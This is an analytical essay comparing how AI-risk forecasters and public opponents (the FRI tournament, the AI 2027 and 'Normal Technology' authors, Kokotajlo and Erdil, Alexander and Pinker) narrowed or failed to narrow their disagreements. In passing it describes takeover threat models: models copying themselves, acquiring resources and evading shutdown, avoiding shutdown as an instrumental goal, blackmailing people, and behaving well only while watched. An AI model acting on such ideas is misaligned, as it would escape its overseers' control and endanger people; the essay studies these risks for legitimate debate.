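Value of discrimination applies the same idea to two people, and measures how much closer they can expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer to a question. In principle, resolving one crux could close almost the entire gap. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine that Alice puts extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise. They differ only because Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so by 2030 they would agree.

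The best shared crux FRI found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 31 December 2030 that the best models could work out how to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and evade attempts to shut them down outside the laboratory. METR, formerly called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much this question would narrow the gap for each of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The pair in the middle had the aliases Blake and Yael:

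| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If the answer is yes, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake will hardly move. If it is no, they will disagree less. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two people's chances of a yes into a single figure of about 22%, which gives this expected gap:

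0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

That is one point less than the current gap, a reduction of about 5% on the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use to measure disagreement.

The result depends heavily on whose probabilities we use. With Yael's probability of 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Yael can't expect to move on average. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. So only Blake expects the question to bring them closer, and Blake expects Yael to do nearly all the moving. The 5% is a compromise between Yael's expectation of almost no convergence and Blake's expectation of about 10%.

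The groups' medians follow the same pattern. If METR found none of these abilities, the concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25% to about 23%. If it did find them, the sceptics' median would rise only from 0.1% to 1%. The median sceptic put the chance of METR finding them at 1%.

The same question would close more of the disagreement for some pairs, including about 23% for Flint, a sceptic, and Riley, a concerned participant. It was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both the ten-minute and the hour-long versions, and no other question was best for more than seven. FRI asked about only one crux at a time, so we can't tell from its data how close the groups would come after several surprising events.

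Participants might also disagree about whether the question has a clear answer. One sceptic pointed out that a model could only barely have all three abilities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that one of the detailed criteria was much harder to meet than the rest, since a human team would need several engineers to do the same thing with a leading model. Some concerned participants even thought that a "yes" would be reassuring, because it would show that testers could catch such abilities in time.

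### Each group's cruxes

The questions that mattered most to one group were mostly different from those that mattered to the other. The medians for some of them were:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
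| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a solution in theory | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

Alignment here means getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend. A theoretical solution to alignment would almost remove the concerned group's worry, but it wouldn't change the median sceptic's view. Sceptics thought theoretical arguments were weak evidence in either direction, and cared more about whether people would develop technology capable of killing everyone or whether an AI would visibly seek power. Faster economic growth, a common topic in public arguments about AI, would make no difference to the median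 person in either group.

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about five AI safety researchers, including Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah. If those researchers became much less worried, so would the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change their views. The sceptics paid most attention to other superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of opinion as a sign that new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but it also means that neither group gave much weight to what the other group's experts already believed, although under Aumann's theorem another honest person's opinion is evidence.

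Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. Ten of the 22 thought a year of more than 15% world economic growth by 2070 would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four thought it would make no difference. Both groups were divided on this. Some reasoned that such growth would require very powerful AI, and others that it would mean people had learned to control AI. Christiano had been willing to bet with Yudkowsky on economic growth, but people who agreed on who won such a bet could still draw opposite conclusions about the danger.

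All these figures are fragile. After about ten minutes on the question, the median concerned participant said that two increasingly deadly AI incidents by 2030 would raise the risk to 37%. When the group spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, below their initial estimate of the risk. Concerned participants also predicted that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, but several lowered them within weeks because policymakers were paying attention to AI. People may not know what would change their minds, and the measures of a crux's value depend on that knowledge.

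### Closer agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. These were human extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10, in each case because of AI. The medians were much closer:

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
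| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within the thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(Medians of separate answers don't have to add up to 100%.) The concerned group therefore gave AI a 40% chance of causing something terrible within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave it 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less about the risk when they consider a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes.

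Including more kinds of bad outcome narrowed the gap between the groups more than extending the period did. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. Including the other bad outcomes by 2100 reduces this to a factor of less than five, and looking ahead a thousand years then reduces it to about 1.3. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about whether AI would kill everyone or cause a bad outcome short of that. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2%.

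The two groups also disagreed when the question included catastrophes with many survivors. Their median probabilities that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 32% and 1%.

The groups also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

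The sceptics gave several reasons for this delay of centuries. The last few per cent of tasks might need people for a long time, as had happened with self-driving cars, and robots might lag far behind software. Governments or companies might decide not to use powerful AI widely. The sceptics gave this about a 20% chance, and the concerned group gave it 4%. The concerned group replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research itself, and that an AI could act in the physical world by persuading, paying or blackmailing people.

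They also disagreed about what goals such an AI would have. Many concerned participants accepted instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will adopt some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Humans could then be an obstacle to almost any goal. The sceptics agreed that this was possible but saw no good evidence that it was likely. They argued that an AI might be indifferent to people, that violence and deception have serious drawbacks, and that a system trained on human data would probably absorb human values.

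Many sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Someone who agrees could support much the same precautions as the concerned group without settling whose probability is right.

### Different starting points

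Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that part of the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that complicated predictions tend to fail. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something much more intelligent.

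One participant in the concerned group called the sceptics' approach "default-success" and the group's own "default-failure". If a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 3%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, with the same chances, the probability of a catastrophe is about 97%. Both calculations are valid, so the two groups disagree about which list of conditions describes the world. A third person could ask whether any item on either list is likely to happen anyway, or whether one failure makes the others more likely.

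The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the summary by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questioned whether this was a general difference in worldview. It may be if concerned participants reason this way about every subject, but if they do it only about AI, it could be special pleading. FRI didn't ask the same people about another subject, so it can't tell which is true.

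Another reader suggested that the difference came from the positions themselves, since people who expect a break with the past need a theory to explain it, while those who expect continuity can cite the past as evidence. The first reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned group much, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is good reason to make them. That reader also took the sceptics' failure to raise their estimates as a sign that the concerned group's arguments were weak, because the sceptics had good forecasting records and little to lose by going up to 2% or 3%.

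This is a fair reason for concerned people to lower their confidence somewhat. How much they should lower it depends on whether skill at forecasting ordinary events a year or two ahead carries over to forecasting an unprecedented event over several decades. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such a long period.

### How the tournament's early forecasts scored

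The tournament's short-range questions provide a first check on the forecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

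| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts had given these results about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but the four results aren't independent, since faster progress in general would raise all four scores.

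Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. For example, both were too optimistic about climate technology, predicting much cheaper green hydrogen than anyone was producing in 2024. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This gives some support to the sceptics' belief that the world usually changes slowly, although that belief misled people about AI. The rules also did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

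FRI found no link between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not reliably more or less worried than the rest, so short-range accuracy has so far given little indication of whose estimate for 2100 to trust. Most of the questions from the 2023 collaboration will have answers by 2030, which will show whether the sceptics or the concerned group better predicted how AI would develop in the short term.

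## Opponents who looked for common ground, 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's participants examined their differences for eight weeks and still disagreed almost as much as when they began. In two later exchanges, well-known opponents agreed on more than they or their host had expected. Two groups that had published rival accounts of AI's future wrote an essay together in November 2025. A year later, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AI to surpass people very soon, talked with Ege Erdil, who thinks it will probably take much longer.

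### Two rival accounts

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more in a decade than the Industrial Revolution did. In their scenario, AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far above human ability, during 2027. Developers slow down in one ending and race in the other. They meant the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later.

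In the same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that they think AI affects society mainly when people deploy it. First, someone has to turn a model into a useful product. Then users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step takes time, and a cleverer model can't remove most of the obstacles by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although everyone can see the drawbacks of keeping it.

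Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider themselves sceptics about AI, which they compare to electricity. They expect its effects to be gradual even if its abilities keep improving quickly, so they think a disappointing new model shouldn't persuade anyone of their view. They also doubt there is a sensible midpoint between their account and their opponents', because each depends on its own explanation of how technology changes society, and mixing them could produce a view that contradicts itself.

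### From rebuttals to a joint essay

The two teams first tried arguing in writing. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by Scott Alexander and the *AI 2027* team, disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI without first solving alignment.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought this reply mostly failed to address their arguments. For example, they had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections. Alexander answered that evolution had never pushed human brains to the limit of forecasting ability. But their prediction was about people with polls, training and computers, and they had explicitly rejected the idea that biology sets the limit. Alexander also treated recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better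 AI, as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor did not, because they thought the main obstacles lay outside the AI.

They therefore declined to write a point-by-point response. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* recommended moderated conversations instead, and they had taken part in eight to ten of these over the previous year. Participants can clear up misunderstandings immediately, and they feel freer to ask stupid questions because they edit the conversation before publishing it.

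The joint essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised that they couldn't. Carlini then drafted an essay from conversations with both teams, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk on 12 November. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland represented *AI 2027*, but Alexander was not an author.

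### What the two teams affirmed and left open

Much of the essay concerns "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which its authors define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper. These are seven of its eleven points of agreement, with the differences that remained:

| Both teams affirmed | The *AI 2027* authors added | Narayanan and Kapoor added |
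|---|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | It may stop being normal somewhat earlier | |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | It will more likely than not arrive by then | Its arrival would mean that their own view had failed |
| AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Some benchmarks indicate how close AI is to automating AI research | People will outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
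| At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at booking a flight | Developers will probably fix such faults within ten years | Fixing them will probably take much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | A technology more important than any before it will soon follow | AI will spread much as earlier technologies did |
| Nobody has solved alignment | A solution is essential for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | Other controls will help to manage AI |
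| A secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous | Automating AI research could cause one | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, could prevent one |

The other four points are about policy. Both teams thought nobody should give current AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They wanted AI companies to disclose their safety measures, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers. They also wanted governments to hire more technical experts, and thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good.

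### Whether loosely worded agreement counts

Some of these statements are compatible with very different forecasts. Both sides wrote that they wouldn't be "that surprised" if AI couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029, which someone could sign whether they thought this 20% or 90% likely. They also agreed that strong AGI will "probably" not arrive before 2029, which is consistent with a 45% chance that it will as well as a 1% chance. The *AI 2027* team admitted that they agreed "only barely", since Kokotajlo's median date was 2030. Sherman Kent's analysts had the same problem when they agreed to write "serious possibility" but had different odds in mind.

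*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) calls a related problem the "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term and seem to agree about goals that they actually dispute. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, notes that definitions of AGI often look alike but differ on whether AI must match people or exceed them, and at which tasks. The joint essay avoids some of this confusion by defining "strong AGI". However, Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI depends on the AI's surroundings as well as the AI itself, and that even afterwards people might not know whether someone had built AGI. The two teams could therefore accept the same definition and still disagree about whether strong AGI had arrived.

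The writing method also made agreement more likely, because each author could keep rewriting a sentence until they accepted it. The workshop is better evidence of agreement, since the people there were looking for disagreements and had no obvious reason to miss them. But its result makes the larger dispute harder to settle, because if both accounts predict nearly the same events for several years, those events will provide little evidence about which account is right.

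One reader of the essay in Asterisk asked what observable evidence in the next two or three years would most change each team's mind. The reader suggested a test case in which AI does 60% to 70% of AI research work by 2027 but people still supply the creative ideas. The essay doesn't settle whether that would count as normal, though its authors said they were working together on ways to tell the two futures apart. Another reader was glad that the authors had weakened expert disagreement as an excuse for abandoning caution.

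Opponents can also agree on an inaccurate forecast. Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. By September 2026, Patel (2026) was asking in *Noam Brown* what "the current explosion of maths progress" implied about automating AI research. If mathematics counts as science, both teams were wrong within a year.

### How the forecasts separated in 2026

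The forecasts behind *AI 2027* became more distinctive during 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

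The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, perhaps mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by then. They now all expected that in 2027 some company would have AI that could fully replace its human researchers, unless people deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Such AI is close to strong AGI, so at least some of them could probably no longer sign the statement about 2029.

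Lifland and colleagues extended the trend in an Anthropic chart of how much research work AI was doing, and projected fully automated researchers in late 2027. Narayanan wrote about what seems to be the same chart, but didn't think it showed that an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI progress) was close. At many companies AI already wrote nearly all the code, but they still needed engineers and were releasing software only moderately faster. Narayanan expected AI research to go the same way, with people doing the work that nobody can specify precisely enough to delegate.

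The *AI 2027* team had asked Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 would look like, and they answered that it would be much like 2025. The coming year should therefore be a better test of the two accounts than the period the two groups discussed at the workshop. Narayanan and Kapoor have also said in advance that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

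*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November 2026, is a conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil. The host, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on "a lot more than I expected". He may have encouraged this by telling them at the start that he hoped for a discussion. They were not defending a motion or competing for an audience vote.

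Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thought AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that misaligned AI would probably be in charge within a couple of years unless people substantially slowed the AI companies down, but that this didn't mean everyone would probably be dead by then. The debaters in Toronto had not stated a similar condition, and the omission had confused their argument about whether AI was a threat.

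Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed most about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI companies have a fixed supply of computing power and little new data from the world, but better AI uses that computing power and data more efficiently to design still better AI. If this continued long enough, it could fit ten years of progress into about six months. Erdil gave the scenario a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years, because he didn't think the evidence justified more confidence. Kokotajlo thought AI research would probably become fully automated in 2027, and that AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would then disappear quickly.

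By Patel's summary, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave over 50%. They agreed that this difference wasn't huge and that the world urgently needed a sensible plan either way. The odds at 50% are four times the odds at 20%, so one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would bring Erdil to 50%. By comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups ended with odds about 208 times apart.

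Their other crux was how well future AIs would treat people once they greatly outnumbered and outthought them. Most current AI models seem fairly nice, but Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how relevant that is. The niceness is useful evidence about later models if it comes from training they will also receive, but much weaker evidence if current models behave well mainly because people can still watch and correct them. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics had likewise expected a system trained on human data to absorb human values, while the concerned group had doubted it.

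### What 2027 can test

Patel reported that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but he expected that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that folded laundry at roughly human speed.

If AI can do both, the result will barely distinguish them, because anyone who expects superintelligence in 2027 should expect at least that much. The intelligence explosion is a better test. Take Kokotajlo's probability as 50% and Erdil's as 20%:

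| | Explosion before 2029 | No explosion before 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 50% |
| Erdil | 20% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.5 for Kokotajlo | 1.6 for Erdil |
| Confidence in that person, starting from 50% | 71% | 62% |

A deliberate slowdown would invalidate the test, since the forecasts by Kokotajlo's group assume there won't be one. None of these predictions tests the crux about how AI will treat people. Someone could be right about the speed of progress and wrong about whether powerful AI will be kind, and by the time anyone knew, it might be too late to do much about it.

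### Agreeing on action without agreeing on forecasts

People can want the same precaution with different forecasts because they only need to agree that the danger is above the level at which it becomes worthwhile. A precaution that works only if the danger is real is worth taking when

probability of the danger × harm prevented > cost of the precaution

Suppose an intelligence explosion would cause 50 units of harm, and either reporting rules or a pause in development could prevent that harm. If the reporting rules themselves cause 1 unit of harm, they are worthwhile when the chance of an explosion is above 2%, so someone who puts the chance at 20% and someone who puts it at 50% should both want them. If a pause causes 15 units of harm, it is worthwhile only when the chance is above 30%, so the two people should disagree about it.

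Kokotajlo and Erdil's conversation roughly fits this pattern. They agreed that governments should stop antagonizing China if they might later need a global treaty with it, but Erdil thought it was too early to pause. The episode's subtitle, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake", suggests that they considered more than the probability of an intelligence explosion. Two people with identical forecasts could still disagree about when a pause would do the most good.

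Kokotajlo's colleagues want a pause in AI research soon. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) responded to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland wanted companies to pause as soon as possible while governments sought an agreement with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he wanted them to resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

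The two sides could also agree on policy because, as the joint essay argues, openness about AI development would be useful even without recursive self-improvement or strong AGI. So Narayanan and Kapoor can support it without accepting even a 2% chance of an intelligence explosion. Narayanan has also called fully closed-loop AI research, with no people involved, a more important and practical target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. This overlaps with the main fear in *AI 2027*, though he doesn't share its forecast.

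Narayanan and Kapoor consider such common ground more important than shared beliefs, and warn that even the easy policies will be hard to put into practice. That seems right, but the agreement may not last once legislators have to decide how strict to make the rules. A reporting rule meant to help society adapt over decades could be much weaker than one meant to catch an intelligence explosion within weeks.

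### Who took part

The choice of participants probably explains much of the agreement. Kokotajlo and Erdil both take an intelligence explosion seriously enough to estimate its probability, and many people would find Erdil's 20% alarming. They were also used to discussing the subject with similar people. Jane Street, which had hosted Hanson and Yudkowsky's live debate in 2011, had announced a panel with Kokotajlo and Erdil for October 2026.

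People with more extreme views did not take part in either exchange. For example, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. They could support the joint essay's transparency rules but would consider them far from sufficient.

By contrast, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) treats the intelligence explosion as speculation that the AI industry has reason to promote. Salvaggio points out that, shortly before selling shares to the public, Anthropic commissioned the METR report that had most persuaded Lifland and colleagues. Anthropic also withheld the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Kokotajlo and Salvaggio would have had to argue about whether to trust the report before they could discuss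 its implications. In a hostile written exchange in 2026, Alexander and Steven Pinker couldn't agree on a format.

The question affects whether opponents agree, as do the people involved. The Forecasting Research Institute's groups came much closer together when asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a thousand years. Seth Herd and a blogger called cousin_it used the same method for two discussions, exchanging private statements and revising them until they were ready to publish. They failed to agree about the risks of making powerful AI obey one person or a few. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) covers their discussion of where people who want to reduce AI risk should put their money and effort. In that discussion, they convinced each other on many points and their positions moved much closer.

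## Alexander and Pinker, 2026: a challenge to debate answered by letter

Scott Alexander and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker disagreed much more at the start than Kokotajlo and Erdil did. In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, and over the next two months they answered each other in long open letters and essays. They argued about whether AI might kill everyone and about what a debate is for.

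Human extinction was already in the news that month. Merchant (2026) recounts in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and said that almost everyone there and at OpenAI saw a decent chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade. Pinker had been sceptical of such fears since at least 2018, when he published *Enlightenment Now*. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that people with these fears build long chains of abstract reasoning from "one dubious assumption after another".

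### The challenge and the refusal

On 20 September, Alexander, who had never debated in public, wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position against someone who would push back. In a second post that day, he accused Pinker of making or spreading personal attacks, such as claims that people fear AI only because they are male or that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy.

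Pinker quoted both posts in his reply of 26 September, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He compared the challenge to a duel in which he chose to fire his pistol into the ground. He apologised for any offence but denied ever having publicly disagreed with Alexander, let alone called him names. He still thought most scenarios of AI doom were preposterous, and said attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

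Pinker called formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He thought that they reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward clever lines and traps, and bring out people's urge to dominate, and that the result depends on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, in which he and Matt Ridley debated Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. Gladwell opened it by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he didn't find the experience edifying.

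The earlier public events support much of Pinker's case. In Toronto, a single vote covered both LeCun's reasons for optimism and Mitchell's very different ones, and the Harvard audience was mostly worried before Soares spoke. But Pinker's objections apply mainly to debates with motions and votes. Kokotajlo and Erdil's conversation had neither, so his objections give much less reason to refuse one like it.

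By Pinker's account, Alexander also wanted to bet on the outcome. Pinker agreed that bets can help people find the truth, but thought they should be about verifiable predictions, not about persuading an audience. He is right, because a bet on the vote gives each advocate another reason to win over the audience, whatever the truth is. In Toronto, such a bet could have depended on who happened to answer an email. A bet on a prediction rewards a better understanding of the world, but Alexander and Pinker would first have to find a suitable prediction, which Christiano and Yudkowsky had struggled to do.

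### Debate as a way to hold someone to account

Alexander answered on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He agreed that in-person debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable. He wanted to read it back to Pinker on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence, and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California bans duels.

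Holding people accountable is a different purpose from finding the truth. A debate could make a public figure answer for careless statements even if nobody in the audience learned anything about AI, and others might then be more careful.

Alexander had once seemed less interested in this. The quotation page *Steven Pinker* quotes Alexander's essay "Rule Thinkers In, Not Out", which called Pinker "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" for readers to evaluate. Alexander thought it made no sense to lose respect for Pinker over stupid remarks about AI. That is good advice for readers who can evaluate the ideas themselves, but many people judge claims about AI by the speaker's reputation, and they are worse off if speakers keep their reputations after repeated mistakes.

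Whether a stage would make people more careful depends on whom it embarrasses. In the earlier example from Worley's game, an advocate with a false belief raised their chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.4 by being selective. Suppose a later confrontation can cost the advocate an amount L. Let q be the chance that this happens to a selective advocate and h the chance that it happens to a candid one. Being selective stops paying when

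(q − h) × L > 0.3

If L is 1, the same size as the reward for winning, and debating on stage embarrasses 60% of selective advocates and 40% of candid ones, the left side is only 0.2. Advocates still gain by being selective, because many people are embarrassed on stage just for being slow or nervous. If written criticism embarrasses 50% of selective advocates and 10% of candid ones, the left side is 0.4, and they no longer gain by it. These numbers are invented, and a letter may hurt less than a public humiliation. But fear of embarrassment isn't enough to make speakers careful if candid ones are nearly as likely to be embarrassed as selective ones.

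Writing makes it easier to tell careful people from careless ones, because readers can check quotations that a live audience would have to take on trust. For example, they can compare Pinker's claim that he attacks only ideas with his 2023 statement in Marginal Revolution, which described a "bad epistemic habit" shared by people worried about AI and parts of the rationality and effective altruism communities. That statement criticizes a group as well as an idea, though it doesn't name Alexander and is milder than the worst attacks he listed.

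Critics have challenged Pinker in writing before. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter “Existential Threats”* examined part of *Enlightenment Now* and reported at least two quotations taken completely out of context. When a piece in Salon accused the book of making misleading claims, Pinker wrote a reply, which Why Evolution Is True published in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). So he was willing to answer a hostile critic without a live debate, although a writer can choose which accusations to answer.

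### Whether intelligence can keep rising

The first of four arguments in Pinker's letter was that people who fear AI have an underdeveloped idea of intelligence. He wrote that they treat it as a single quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to AI, and finally to an all-knowing superintelligence. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems but not others, and that its knowledge of the world is limited to what it can learn by observation and experiment.

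Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He argued that AI will at some point pass human intelligence. He accepted that progress will eventually level off, but saw no compelling reason for it to do so just below the human level.

He also defended the idea of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g* and that Pinker himself has written about. Alexander cited studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Across generations of AI, the models best at translating languages also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in those skills.

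This answers part of Pinker's argument by showing that one mechanism can be good at many things. But the comparison between generations of AI is weaker evidence than it looks. Among children of different ages, those with bigger feet know more words, but only because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models may be better at everything because developers have improved many separate things at once. Comparing models built at the same time with similar resources would better test whether they have anything like *g*.

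The danger also doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. An AI could be dangerous if it were better than people at the abilities needed to take control, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, even if it were bad at other things, such as writing poetry. So Alexander could be right to worry even if Pinker is right that intelligence is a collection of separate abilities.

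Pinker's point about observation and experiment is harder to answer with examples of models getting smarter. Alexander mentioned that an internal OpenAI model had solved Navier-Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. This is strong evidence that AI can reason better than people about some very hard problems. But a mathematician can find a proof without observing the world, while someone designing a new weapon or factory has to test what works. We can't learn from better test scores or a proof how many experiments a very intelligent AI would need, or how quickly it could run them.

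Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which opens with a section called "Really? Really?". *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review in the novelist's voice, credits Pinker with calling intelligence a mechanism rather than an elixir, which is essentially the position he had taken in September. When Alexander claims that AI will be smarter than humans, Robbins has Rand interrupt with "Smarter at what?" Neither man answers that question in his general description of intelligence.

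This may not have been the crux. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics also expected AI to outperform people this century, but still thought an existential catastrophe very unlikely. If Pinker is like them, he might accept that AI will become much more intelligent and still not worry much.

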